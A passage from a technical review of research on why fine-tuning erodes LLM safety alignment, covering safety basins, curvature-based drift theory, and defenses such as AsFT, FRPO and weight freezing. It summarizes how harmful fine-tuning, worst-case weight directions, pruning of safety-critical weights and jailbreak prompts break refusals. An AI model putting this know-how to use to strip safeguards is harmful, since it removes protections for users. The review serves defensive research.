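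A later study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite ranking. The researchers computed VISAGE from 100 random directions and then fine-tuned two models on 3,000 benign examples from Dolly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a score of 78.5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 67.7, so Qwen should have lost less safety. With randomly chosen examples, however, its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, while Llama's rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. Qwen also ended up less safe than Llama with two other selections of examples. The two scores are hard to compare because the researchers adjusted the range of perturbations to each model, but the result does not support using VISAGE to predict how much safety a model will lose.

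For each model, the fine-tuned versions with the lowest VISAGE scores also had the highest attack success rates. But both were measured after fine-tuning, so this shows only that the model and its surroundings became less safe together. It doesn't show that VISAGE can predict the damage.

The landscape depends on the system prompt and the test requests as well as the weights. Removing the default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, cut the VISAGE score of an early Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8. Peng and colleagues also tried six jailbreak prompts that attackers had designed to get around Llama 2's refusals, and four worked. Some small random changes to the weights made the model considerably safer against these prompts, so by that test the aligned weights were not at the bottom of a basin.

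Keyword scoring is less of a problem near the edge of the basin than farther out, where it counts gibberish as a successful attack. Llama 2 produced gibberish at $\alpha=\pm0.5$, but at $\alpha=-0.25$ it wrote fluently, solved a simple arithmetic problem and began to answer a harmful request. Its text stayed fluent until $\alpha$ passed about 0.4 in either direction, and scoring with Llama Guard 2, a judge model, gave the same basin shape. So there is a region where the model is coherent but no longer refuses, and beyond it a region where its output is gibberish.

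### Why random directions look so safe

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the method to math, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. They added Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight, without layer normalization. Different random directions gave nearly identical results, so they call this the "most-case" landscape. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the safety score did not change until the noise exceeded 0.001 per weight, and the math and knowledge scores held until 0.0015.

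Chen and colleagues found basins for capabilities too, where Peng and colleagues had found a gradual decline, and they attribute the difference to scoring. Scores based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly, while counting right and wrong answers hides any change too small to turn an answer from right to wrong or back. The same applies to refusals. If a model always picks the most probable opening, it will refuse just as reliably when the probability of refusing is 60% as when it is 99%. Some of the flatness of a safety basin must therefore come from counting refusals instead of measuring their probability.

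Chen and colleagues argue that there is more to it, because noisy copies of Qwen refused the same request in different words. But the refusals they print all open with the same phrase, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with", and differ only afterward. Since alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, the noise may have been too weak to change the opening.

They put the radius of the basin at about 251 for this model, which is the total length of noise of size 0.003 in 7 billion weights ($0.003\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}$). This is a rough figure, as they also use noise sizes of 0.01 and 0.03 elsewhere. They compare it with the length of some actual changes to the model:

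| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise, radius of the basin | 251 |
| Going back to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

The base model, which has had no refusal training, is only a tenth of the radius away from the aligned model. So the basin can't be a ball centered on the aligned model. Chen and colleagues note that all these fine-tuning runs end within the basin, and they take this as support for the view that staying inside it preserves a model's abilities. But when they moved along the direction of the harmful fine-tuning, safety collapsed quickly, while math, coding and knowledge stayed intact.

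Random noise, even a great deal of it, gives almost no information about how a model behaves along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, because almost none of the noise lies along any one direction chosen in advance. A random step of total length 251 moves the model only about 0.003 along that direction, whereas fine-tuning on the harmful examples moved it 0.071, more than 20 times as far. Random noise is poor at reversing the alignment update for the same reason.

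At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the most damaging direction. Along this "worst-case" direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The line from the Qwen model to an official version fine-tuned for longer texts was about as flat as a random direction, and the line toward a version trained on Alpaca was steeper. They also compared two directions computed from programming examples with the same requests but different answers. The direction from answers with hidden security flaws had a much narrower safety basin than the direction from correct answers, although general knowledge was equally stable along both.

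The most-case basins grew with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Chen and colleagues infer that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning. That may be true for benign data. When Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion weights on grade-school math, the larger ones kept more of their safety for a given change in outputs (*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026). But Chen and colleagues' inference is a poor guide to harmful data, since Hossain and colleagues broke even larger models with very few harmful examples.

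### A guarantee, and how far it reaches

A basin in random directions does put some limit on the damage in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues derive it from randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that small changes cannot alter a model's behavior much. Suppose that one adds fresh noise of size $\sigma$ to every weight before using the model, and that its average safety score with this noise is $p$. After fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $r$ in any direction, the average score of the noisy model is at least

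$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations on a bell curve into a probability. The reason is that averaging over noise blurs the landscape, and a blurred landscape cannot have a cliff much sharper than the blur.

The guarantee is real but covers only very small movements. With $\sigma=0.003$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed score is 83% after a movement of 0.001. Chen and colleagues put the guaranteed region at about 0.01, where the formula with these values gives only 2%. Every fine-tuning run in the table above moved further than 0.01. To guarantee a 50% score after the harmful run's movement of 0.071, the model would have to remain 90% safe under noise of about 0.055 per weight. That is nearly three times the size of a typical weight, if we take that size to be 0.02 as in the previous section's example.

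The guarantee also covers only the noisy model, not the original. It improves in proportion to the basin's width, so widening the basin is worthwhile in principle, but no plausible widening would extend the proof to ordinary fine-tuning.

### The narrow basin and the way back to the base model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use "narrow safety basin" as a technical term. They draw the landscape along two specific directions. One, $\hat d_{\text{aligned}}$, is the direction of the alignment update, and the other, $\hat d_{\text{harm}}$, is the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the weights. The basin is the set of movements $(\alpha,\beta)$ for which

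$$S(\theta+\alpha\hat d_{\text{aligned}}+\beta\hat d_{\text{harm}})\le S_{\text{threshold}},\quad |\alpha|\le\epsilon_1,\ |\beta|\le\epsilon_2,\ \epsilon_1\gg\epsilon_2$$

In other words, it is a corridor, long in the alignment direction and narrow in the harmful one. They measured the largest movement each model could tolerate:

| Direction | Llama 2 | Qwen 2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment update | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
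| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The corridor is 13 to 67 times as long as it is wide. One weakness of the measure is that it takes the largest safe movement in either direction along the alignment update. A model could therefore score high by tolerating a long step forward, which exaggerates the alignment, even if it tolerated only a short step backward, toward the base model.

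Yang and colleagues also measured the angle between the harmful update and the alignment update, which bears on whether harmful fine-tuning takes a model back to its base. For Llama-2-7B, the cosine averaged 0.00063 and hardly varied between 10 and 500 training examples. They report 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the alignment update than random directions are, and treat this as evidence that the alignment direction has a special role in safety.

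The random baseline of 0.0085 is too high for a model of this size. By the formula in the previous section, two random directions among 7 billion weights should have a cosine of about 0.00001. A cosine of 0.0085 would fit about 8,800 dimensions, so perhaps the researchers averaged over small blocks of weights. The harmful cosine is smaller than chance if they measured it over blocks of that size, but about 66 times larger than chance if they measured it over the whole model, which would reverse their conclusion.

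Either way it is close to zero, and that is bad news for the idea that harmful fine-tuning undoes the alignment update. Suppose the harmful update were as long as the alignment update and pointed slightly backward, with a cosine of −0.00063. It would cancel 0.06% of the alignment update and still leave the model much further from its base than before. (The published cosines are positive, which at face value would mean a slight movement away from the base model.)

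The distances that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen lead to the same conclusion without using angles. Their harmful run moved the weights by 0.071, while the base model was 26 away. Even if the weights had moved straight toward the base model, this would have undone less than 0.3% of the alignment update. At least in Llama 2, the landscape is also flat for the first part of the path back to the base model. If fine-tuning restores pretrained behavior, then, it must do so without restoring the pretrained weights. The model's outputs or internal activations could still revert, which is part of the rival explanation discussed later.

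A cosine computed over the whole model could also miss a reversal in a few important weights. Bach and colleagues looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most within a given part of the network. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found cosines of up to 0.28 between the gradients of benign training examples and the direction back to the base model, compared with about 0.025 expected by chance. They found no such effect in the middle layers, and regard the results as preliminary support for a partial reversal. However, the examples that damaged safety most had a cosine of 0.276 and the milder ones 0.244, so the angle explains little of why some examples do so much more damage than others.

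### Whether leaving the basin explains anything

Peng and colleagues write that fine-tuning compromises safety by dragging the model out of the safety basin, and that safety stays intact as long as the model remains inside. But they define the basin by safety, so a model that has stopped refusing is outside it by definition, whatever caused the change. Saying that the model left the basin therefore doesn't explain why it stopped refusing.

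Their plot of the fine-tuning path has the same problem. They drew a line from the aligned model to the final, harmful one and marked where each epoch fell along it. The line had to end at an unsafe model because they chose one as the endpoint. The protective effect of safe examples does not depend on a basin either. Those examples reward refusals directly, which should help whatever the landscape looks like, and the forgetting account predicts the same result.

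The claim that the basin has a steep edge is more substantial, since safety could instead have declined gradually with distance. It implies that a model may look unharmed for a while and then suddenly become unsafe. But this claim too describes how safety is lost without explaining why fine-tuning moves the model toward the edge.

The basin explains the loss of safety only if some feature of the landscape that researchers can measure or change beforehand affects what fine-tuning does. VISAGE has not been shown to be such a feature, and curvature, the subject of the next section, is a better candidate. The most direct test is to change the landscape, or steer fine-tuning through it, and see whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

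### Flattening the region beforehand

Sabbaghi and colleagues did the first of these with Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of a model's answers. FRPO maximizes the lowest average reward that any nearby model would get, where "nearby" means within a fixed KL divergence of the model's outputs. Since this neighborhood does not depend on safety, the method avoids the circular definition.

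There is no need to search through all the nearby models, because the worst case has a simple formula. If $r$ is the reward for an answer, FRPO maximizes

$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

plus a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the training more cautious. Take one model whose answers all earn 0.9 and another that earns 1.0 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. Their average reward is the same, but with $\lambda=0.2$ the first scores 0.90 and the second only 0.45. This makes sense for fine-tuning, which can easily make an occasional bad answer more common but needs a larger change in the outputs to introduce one that the model almost never gives.

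The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, or FRPO, which is based on it. Both methods made the models about equally safe. After further training on Alpaca or grade-school math, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. The Mistral version of FRPO also kept more of its safety across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings. Learning less during fine-tuning does not explain this, since it scored 56.2% on math afterwards, against 55.5% for the GRPO version.

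At the start of fine-tuning, the GRPO models had the higher safety reward, and they fell behind only as their outputs drifted further from the original. This timing fits the landscape account well, with the GRPO models starting on a high, sharp peak and the others on a slightly lower plateau.

FRPO also helped preserve a skill unrelated to safety. The researchers trained a Qwen model on math with either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned it on programming. Accuracy on a math test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with the best FRPO setting, while the programming scores were almost identical. So flattening seems to protect trained behavior in general, not just refusals.

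However, FRPO flattens the landscape of outputs, whereas a safety basin is a region of weights. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried a method that acts on weights, combining GRPO with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. This preserved more safety than GRPO alone, but less than FRPO. Chen and colleagues widened the basin in weight space more directly, by adding random noise to the weights throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, their model's loss on text like the pretraining data rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 after normal pretraining. But the model had only 127 million weights and did not refuse requests even before fine-tuning.

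These experiments are the best evidence that the shape of the landscape matters, because the researchers changed that shape before fine-tuning began. But Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned only on benign data, so we don't yet know whether safety training in a flatter region would also survive fine-tuning on harmful examples.

### Steering fine-tuning through the basin

Yang and colleagues left the aligned model alone and constrained the fine-tuning instead. Their method, AsFT, splits each change in the weights into a part along the alignment update and a part at right angles to it, $\Delta W_\perp$, and penalizes the second part:

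$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|\Delta W_\perp\|^2$$

They tested it on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were news stories to sort by topic. The harmful score is the percentage of new harmful requests that the model answers unsafely.

| Model | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
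| Llama-2-7B | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 15.2 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2 | 5.2 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0 | 6.0 | 88.3 | 86.6 |

AsFT is an impressive defense. In Llama 2 it still worked when 20% of the data was harmful, cutting the harmful score from 46.8 to 6.0. But it is much weaker as evidence for a narrow corridor, because Yang and colleagues report near-zero cosines between harmful updates and the alignment direction. If the alignment update is a single direction, as in their definition of the basin, a cosine of 0.00063 means that only about 0.00004% of a harmful update's squared length lies along it. AsFT penalizes the rest, which in practice is almost the same as penalizing any movement away from the aligned weights.

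The same arithmetic explains a result that seems to favor the corridor. When the researchers instead penalized movement along the alignment update, the harmful score stayed high however strong the penalty was. Fine-tuning hardly moves the weights in that direction, so there was almost nothing to penalize. The proper control would be a penalty on distance regardless of direction, set to give the same task accuracy. The closest method they tested is Lisa, an earlier defense that also limits how far the weights drift, which left Llama 2 with a harmful score of 16.8. Lisa also differs from AsFT in other ways, so its score doesn't settle whether the direction of the penalty matters.

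A variant of AsFT, intended for when the base model is unavailable, comes closer to isolating the effect of direction. It uses harmful data to estimate a few dangerous directions and steers fine-tuning away from them, leaving all others unrestricted. This lowered Llama 2's average harmful score across five dataset sizes by about two-fifths, from 14.8 to 9.0, while task accuracy stayed at about 84%.

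## Sharp curvature and the drift of training into it

The loss of safety from training on math problems or dialogue summaries is harder to explain than the loss from training on harmful examples. If refusals depend on only a few of the billions of directions in parameter space, training on an unrelated task should miss them. Springer and colleagues propose that it does at first, but that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of training toward them. They call the resulting damage inevitable, a much stronger claim than their proof and experiments support.

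### How much of the model refusals depend on

Much of the evidence that safety depends on a small part of a model comes from pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how important each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat was for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that ranked high for refusals but not for instructions. Removing under 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they removed the top weights for refusals whether or not those weights also ranked high for instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%, which indicates that many of the weights that matter most for refusals also matter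 for other tasks.

Springer and colleagues cite the 3% figure as a sign that safety lies in a low-dimensional subspace. But 3% of a 7-billion-weight model is 210 million weights, and a random update would put about 3% of its squared length in those weights. The puzzle is serious only if safety depends on far fewer directions than that.

Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning on Alpaca. With 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% without freezing, still 91% when they froze the 48% of weights most important for safety, and 85% when they froze 67%. Freezing helped more with ten examples: the rate fell from 53% to 34% with 48% of weights frozen, and to 23% with 67% frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, fine-tuning can break safety without overwriting a small, fixed set of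 weights.

### Why a random update should be harmless

The Fisher information matrix measures how much each direction matters. Let $s(x,y)$ be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The matrix is the average of $s$ times its own transpose, over safety-related requests and the answers the aligned model would give to them. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, the safety loss is then approximately

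$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\left[s\,s^{\top}\right]$$

This extends the two-weight formula from the first section to any number of weights. $F$ always has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the losses along these directions add up. The loss along each is half the curvature, given by the eigenvalue, times the squared distance moved. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive subspace as the $d$ directions with the highest curvature.

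They then ask what would happen if benign fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. In a model with $n$ weights, a random step puts on average $d/n$ of its squared length into the sensitive subspace. For 10 sensitive directions among 7 billion, that is about 1.4 billionths. A step of length $\eta$ has an expected safety loss of

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\text{Tr}(F)$$

where $\text{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of all the curvatures. Suppose the ten sensitive directions each have a curvature of 100 and the others have none. A random step of length 0.1 raises the safety loss by about 0.0000000007, whereas the same step along one of the ten raises it by 0.5. If benign updates were random, nobody would have noticed that they affect safety.

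The puzzle has two possible explanations. Benign updates may overlap with the sensitive directions from the start, because the weights that produce refusals are also used for other tasks. Or the initial update may miss the sensitive directions, with the damage coming later. Springer and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility but concentrate on the second.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

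Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. $P$ picks out the part of a movement that lies in the sensitive subspace. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ sensitive directions each have a curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the curvatures of all the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
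- Initial orthogonality: the part of $g$ inside the sensitive subspace has a length of at most $\varepsilon$.
- Curvature coupling: $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ge\gamma$, for some positive $\gamma$.

In the coupling term, $Hg$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along it. $P$ keeps only the part of that change inside the sensitive subspace, and $F^{1/2}$ multiplies each remaining component by the square root of its curvature. The coupling is therefore large when training bends toward directions in which safety is fragile.

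To follow the path, they replace separate gradient steps with smooth motion, called gradient flow, in which the weights always move at velocity $-g$. Time $t$ then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The acceleration is the rate of change of the velocity. Since the weights are moving along $-g$, the gradient changes at the rate $-Hg$ and the velocity at the rate $+Hg$. As with a falling object, the displacement is velocity times time plus half the acceleration times time squared:

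$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,Hg+O(t^3)$$

The last term stands for corrections that shrink at least as fast as $t^3$. Inside the sensitive subspace, the first term nearly vanishes because of the initial orthogonality, so the second term dominates and the drift grows as $t^2$. Safety loss grows with the square of the drift, so it grows as $t^4$.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the safety curvature be 100 along $w_1$ and 0.01 along $w_2$, as before, and let the fine-tuning loss be $w_2+w_1w_2$. Both weights start at zero, where the fine-tuning loss slopes only along $w_2$. Once $w_2$ has moved to $-t$, the slope along $w_1$ is $-t$, which pushes $w_1$ upward. By time $t$, $w_1$ has moved about $t^2/2$, which adds $\tfrac12\times100\times(t^2/2)^2$, or $12.5\,t^4$, to the safety loss.

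| Training time | Movement of $w_1$ | Safety loss from $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the fine-tuning loss had sloped along $w_1$ from the start, the movement would have grown as $t$ and the loss as $t^2$, so doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only 4. With growth as $t^4$, only a sixteenth of the final damage has occurred halfway through training. Springer and colleagues give this as the reason safety seems to fail suddenly.

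### Gaps in the proof

Their corollary states that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. This appears to count the curvature twice, because the definition of $\gamma$ already includes $F^{1/2}$. In the two-weight example, $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{100}\times1=10$, and $\gamma^2t^4/8$ gives the correct loss of $12.5\,t^4$. Another factor of $\lambda$ would make it a hundred times too large. The proof in their appendix arrives at $\gamma^2t^4$. The extra factor does not change the fourth-power dependence on $t$.

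A more serious problem is the error term. The Fisher formula is only the leading part of the safety loss, and the proof allows for an error proportional to $t^3$. It therefore shows only that the loss is at least

$$\tfrac18\gamma^2t^4-Kt^3$$

for some constant $K$, ignoring the small initial overlap. For small enough $t$ the second term is the larger, and the bound only says that the loss exceeds a negative number. The fourth power wins once $t$ is greater than $8K/\gamma^2$, but by then the approximations, which require a small $t$, may have failed. KL divergence cannot be negative, which limits the cubic error along nearly flat directions, so a more careful proof might close the gap. As written, the corollary doesn't establish fourth-power growth in early training.

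The sensitive subspace also rotates as the weights move. In their appendix, Springer and colleagues correct for this rotation with the term $-\rho t^2$, which has the same power of $t$ as the drift and could cancel it, although they describe the rotation as adding only constant factors and lower-order corrections. They require $\gamma>\rho$ to rule out cancellation, but their bound on the drift is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\rho t^2$ plus smaller terms, which is positive only if $\gamma>2\rho$.

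### What the experiments tested

To test for low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions by random projection and built a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. In every case a few eigenvalues were far larger than the rest. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions safety depends on. The sharp drop to zero after the first 100 is therefore a result of the sample size, and only the steep decline before it is informative.

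Guo and colleagues more usefully compared 100 safety examples with 100 science questions, using the same rank limit for both. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science. So sensitivity is more concentrated for refusals, but it is fairly concentrated for science questions too. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), the gradient from a single refusal example had a subspace similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from a whole batch, where 1 is a perfect match. This also suggests that few directions are involved, although we would expect refusals to have similar gradients because they often begin alike.

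Springer and colleagues then tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions is associated with harm. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a judge model rate their answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
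| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Grade-school math | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial tips | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Poor medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Their overlap score is $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, computed on the compressed matrices, where $\Delta\theta$ is the total weight change from fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the financial and medical datasets scored about as high as the explicitly harmful one, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples did great damage, but their overlap score did not clearly separate them from the benign data. The benign group also includes the math problems, which took Qwen to 3.42, not far below the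 3.78 it reached with the financial advice.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, and that it makes second-order effects more important. The second suggestion doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the score uses the final change in weights, which already includes any drift that curvature caused.

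For the same reason, the overlap score cannot distinguish drift from overlap that existed at the start. It also grows with the square of the distance moved, so datasets that move the weights further will tend to score higher whatever the direction of movement. A comparison with random updates of the same length would have helped.

The main text and appendices contain no direct measurement of the fourth-power rate, no curve of safety loss over training time, and no estimate of $\gamma$. The curvature condition needs only $Hg$, which one can estimate by taking a small step along the gradient and measuring how the gradient changes. Springer and colleagues say that computing the necessary curvature takes too much compute, but that is true of the full Hessian, not of $Hg$. The growth rate would be even easier to check. One could measure the KL divergence on harmful requests at many points early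 in fine-tuning and plot it against training time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The slope would be about 4 if training drifts into the sharp directions and about 2 if it overlaps with them from the start.

Guo and colleagues come closer to testing whether the initial direction matters. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a different ranking method, the rate was 66.7%, and the selected examples did slightly more damage than random ones to a version of the model with extra refusal training. So avoiding an obvious conflict at the start offers limited protection, as the drift account predicts. But a gradient that differs from the harmful ones can still overlap with the sensitive directions,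 so simple overlap could also explain the result.

### Whether the damage is inevitable

The word "inevitable" applies only to models and tasks that meet the three conditions, and the third assumes most of the conclusion. It says that training accelerates into the sensitive subspace, but not why an ordinary task would cause this. If a random gradient misses ten directions among 7 billion, so does a random acceleration. Weights shared between refusals and other behavior could produce this acceleration, but they could also make the gradient overlap with the subspace from the start, and then drift would not be needed.

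The results in the table are also hard to reconcile with the claim that fine-tuning inevitably erodes safety. With LoRA, the Llama model's harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or math, even though Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found small or even favorable changes after moderate LoRA training. In addition, the theory treats any departure from the aligned model's answers as a loss, so a model that became safer, as Qwen-4B did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, would also have a positive "safety loss".

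The proof covers only a small region of unspecified size around the aligned weights, and refusals may well survive throughout that region. Consider a model that can only refuse or comply, with the probability depending on a single score, and suppose it refuses 99% of the time. For the change in score that lowers this rate to 50%, the Fisher approximation behind the fourth-power law gives a KL divergence of 0.10, about a sixth of the true value of 0.64.

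Springer and colleagues also argue that existing defenses must fail because they guard against the initial gradient but not the later drift. This objection is fair against a defense that checks the gradient once, before training, but less convincing against one that removes the sensitive part of every step. Such a defense keeps the weights from moving within the original sensitive subspace, whatever the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. The subspace could still rotate, but in their appendix they give only an upper limit on that rotation and don't show that it must be large enough to do harm. Replaying safety data could also weaken the coupling, because it changes the fine-tuning loss itself.

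A fixed safeguard can last through ordinary training. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) ran safety examples through a model and found the directions in which the inputs to each weight matrix varied most. They rewrote the weights in coordinates based on those directions, froze the coefficients that refusals were most sensitive to, and fine-tuned the rest. They chose the coordinates and the coefficients to freeze only once, before fine-tuning.

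In a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 53.8%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing half of the original weights lowered the rate to 18.4%, and freezing 10% of the new coefficients lowered it to 14.7%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained for three epochs on math, the rate was 20.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.9% with the new method, while math accuracy fell slightly, from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients worked about as well as freezing 10%, which fits the idea that a small part of the right coordinate system matters most.

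But the coordinates may matter less than Kim and colleagues suggest. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates already lowered the second model's rate to 9.2%. Freezing worked much less well for Wei and colleagues, perhaps because fine-tuning on math problems weakens refusals less than fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions does.

### Sensitive directions need not be specific to safety

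*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the idea of a sensitive subspace. The researchers took the main directions of the alignment update in each weight matrix of five Llama and Qwen models as a candidate "safety subspace". They fine-tuned the aligned models on either math or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the new update that lay in some of those directions.

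The top directions contained no more of the squared length of either the harmful update or the math update than a random selection did, but they had a larger effect on behavior. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Math gain, random quarter | Math gain, top quarter | Harm increase, random quarter | Harm increase, top quarter |
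|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% | 35% | 24% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21% | 43% | 20% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% | 27% | 12% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 0% | 17% | 32% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, which amplify useful and harmful training alike. They did amplify both in four of the five models, but "alike" is a little strong even if noise explains part of the difference, because the advantage was clearly greater for harm in Llama-2 and the two larger Qwen models. Noise is possible because the math accuracies are published to only two decimals and Qwen2.5 7B gained just 7 points in total.

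In another experiment they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update that lay in the top alignment directions. This reduced harmfulness, but no faster than removing random directions did, and it lowered math accuracy more. They also compared the main directions of the alignment, harmful and math updates. All three pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most. In the aligned models, the harmful and math updates overlapped most.

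Springer and colleagues measure how steeply refusals change along each direction at the aligned weights. Ponkshe and colleagues measure the directions in which training actually moved the weights, and ask whether any are specific to safety. The findings are compatible, because a direction can be equally steep for refusals and for math. But Ponkshe and colleagues' results cast doubt on the assumption of initial orthogonality. If math training and harmful training mostly use the same directions, there is less reason to expect an unrelated task to miss the sensitive ones at first, and the puzzle may come largely from treating benign updates as random.

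Wei and colleagues found weights whose removal hurt refusals much more than general ability, but they had deliberately excluded weights that were important for both. Their finding is compatible with the idea that fine-tuning normally changes refusals and other behavior together, because some weights can still matter mainly for refusals.

### Flatter after alignment, sharper after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues tracked the curvature of safety across training in Llama models, using the largest eigenvalue of each layer's Fisher matrix. Additional refusal training lowered this curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples, it kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the corresponding curvature for those questions rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude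 that alignment depends on a narrow route from the model's internal recognition of a harmful request to its refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this route near the output.

The hundredfold drop in curvature that Guo and colleagues report could be compatible with Springer and colleagues' account, even though in that account alignment leaves the model in a sharply curved region. Springer and colleagues need a few directions to be much more sharply curved than the rest at one point, while Guo and colleagues report how curvature changes from one model to another. If curvature fell a hundredfold in every direction, the same few directions would still stand out. The drop also appears to be measured from the Instruct model, which already refused most harmful requests, so it does not show how alignment as a whole changed the base model's curvature.

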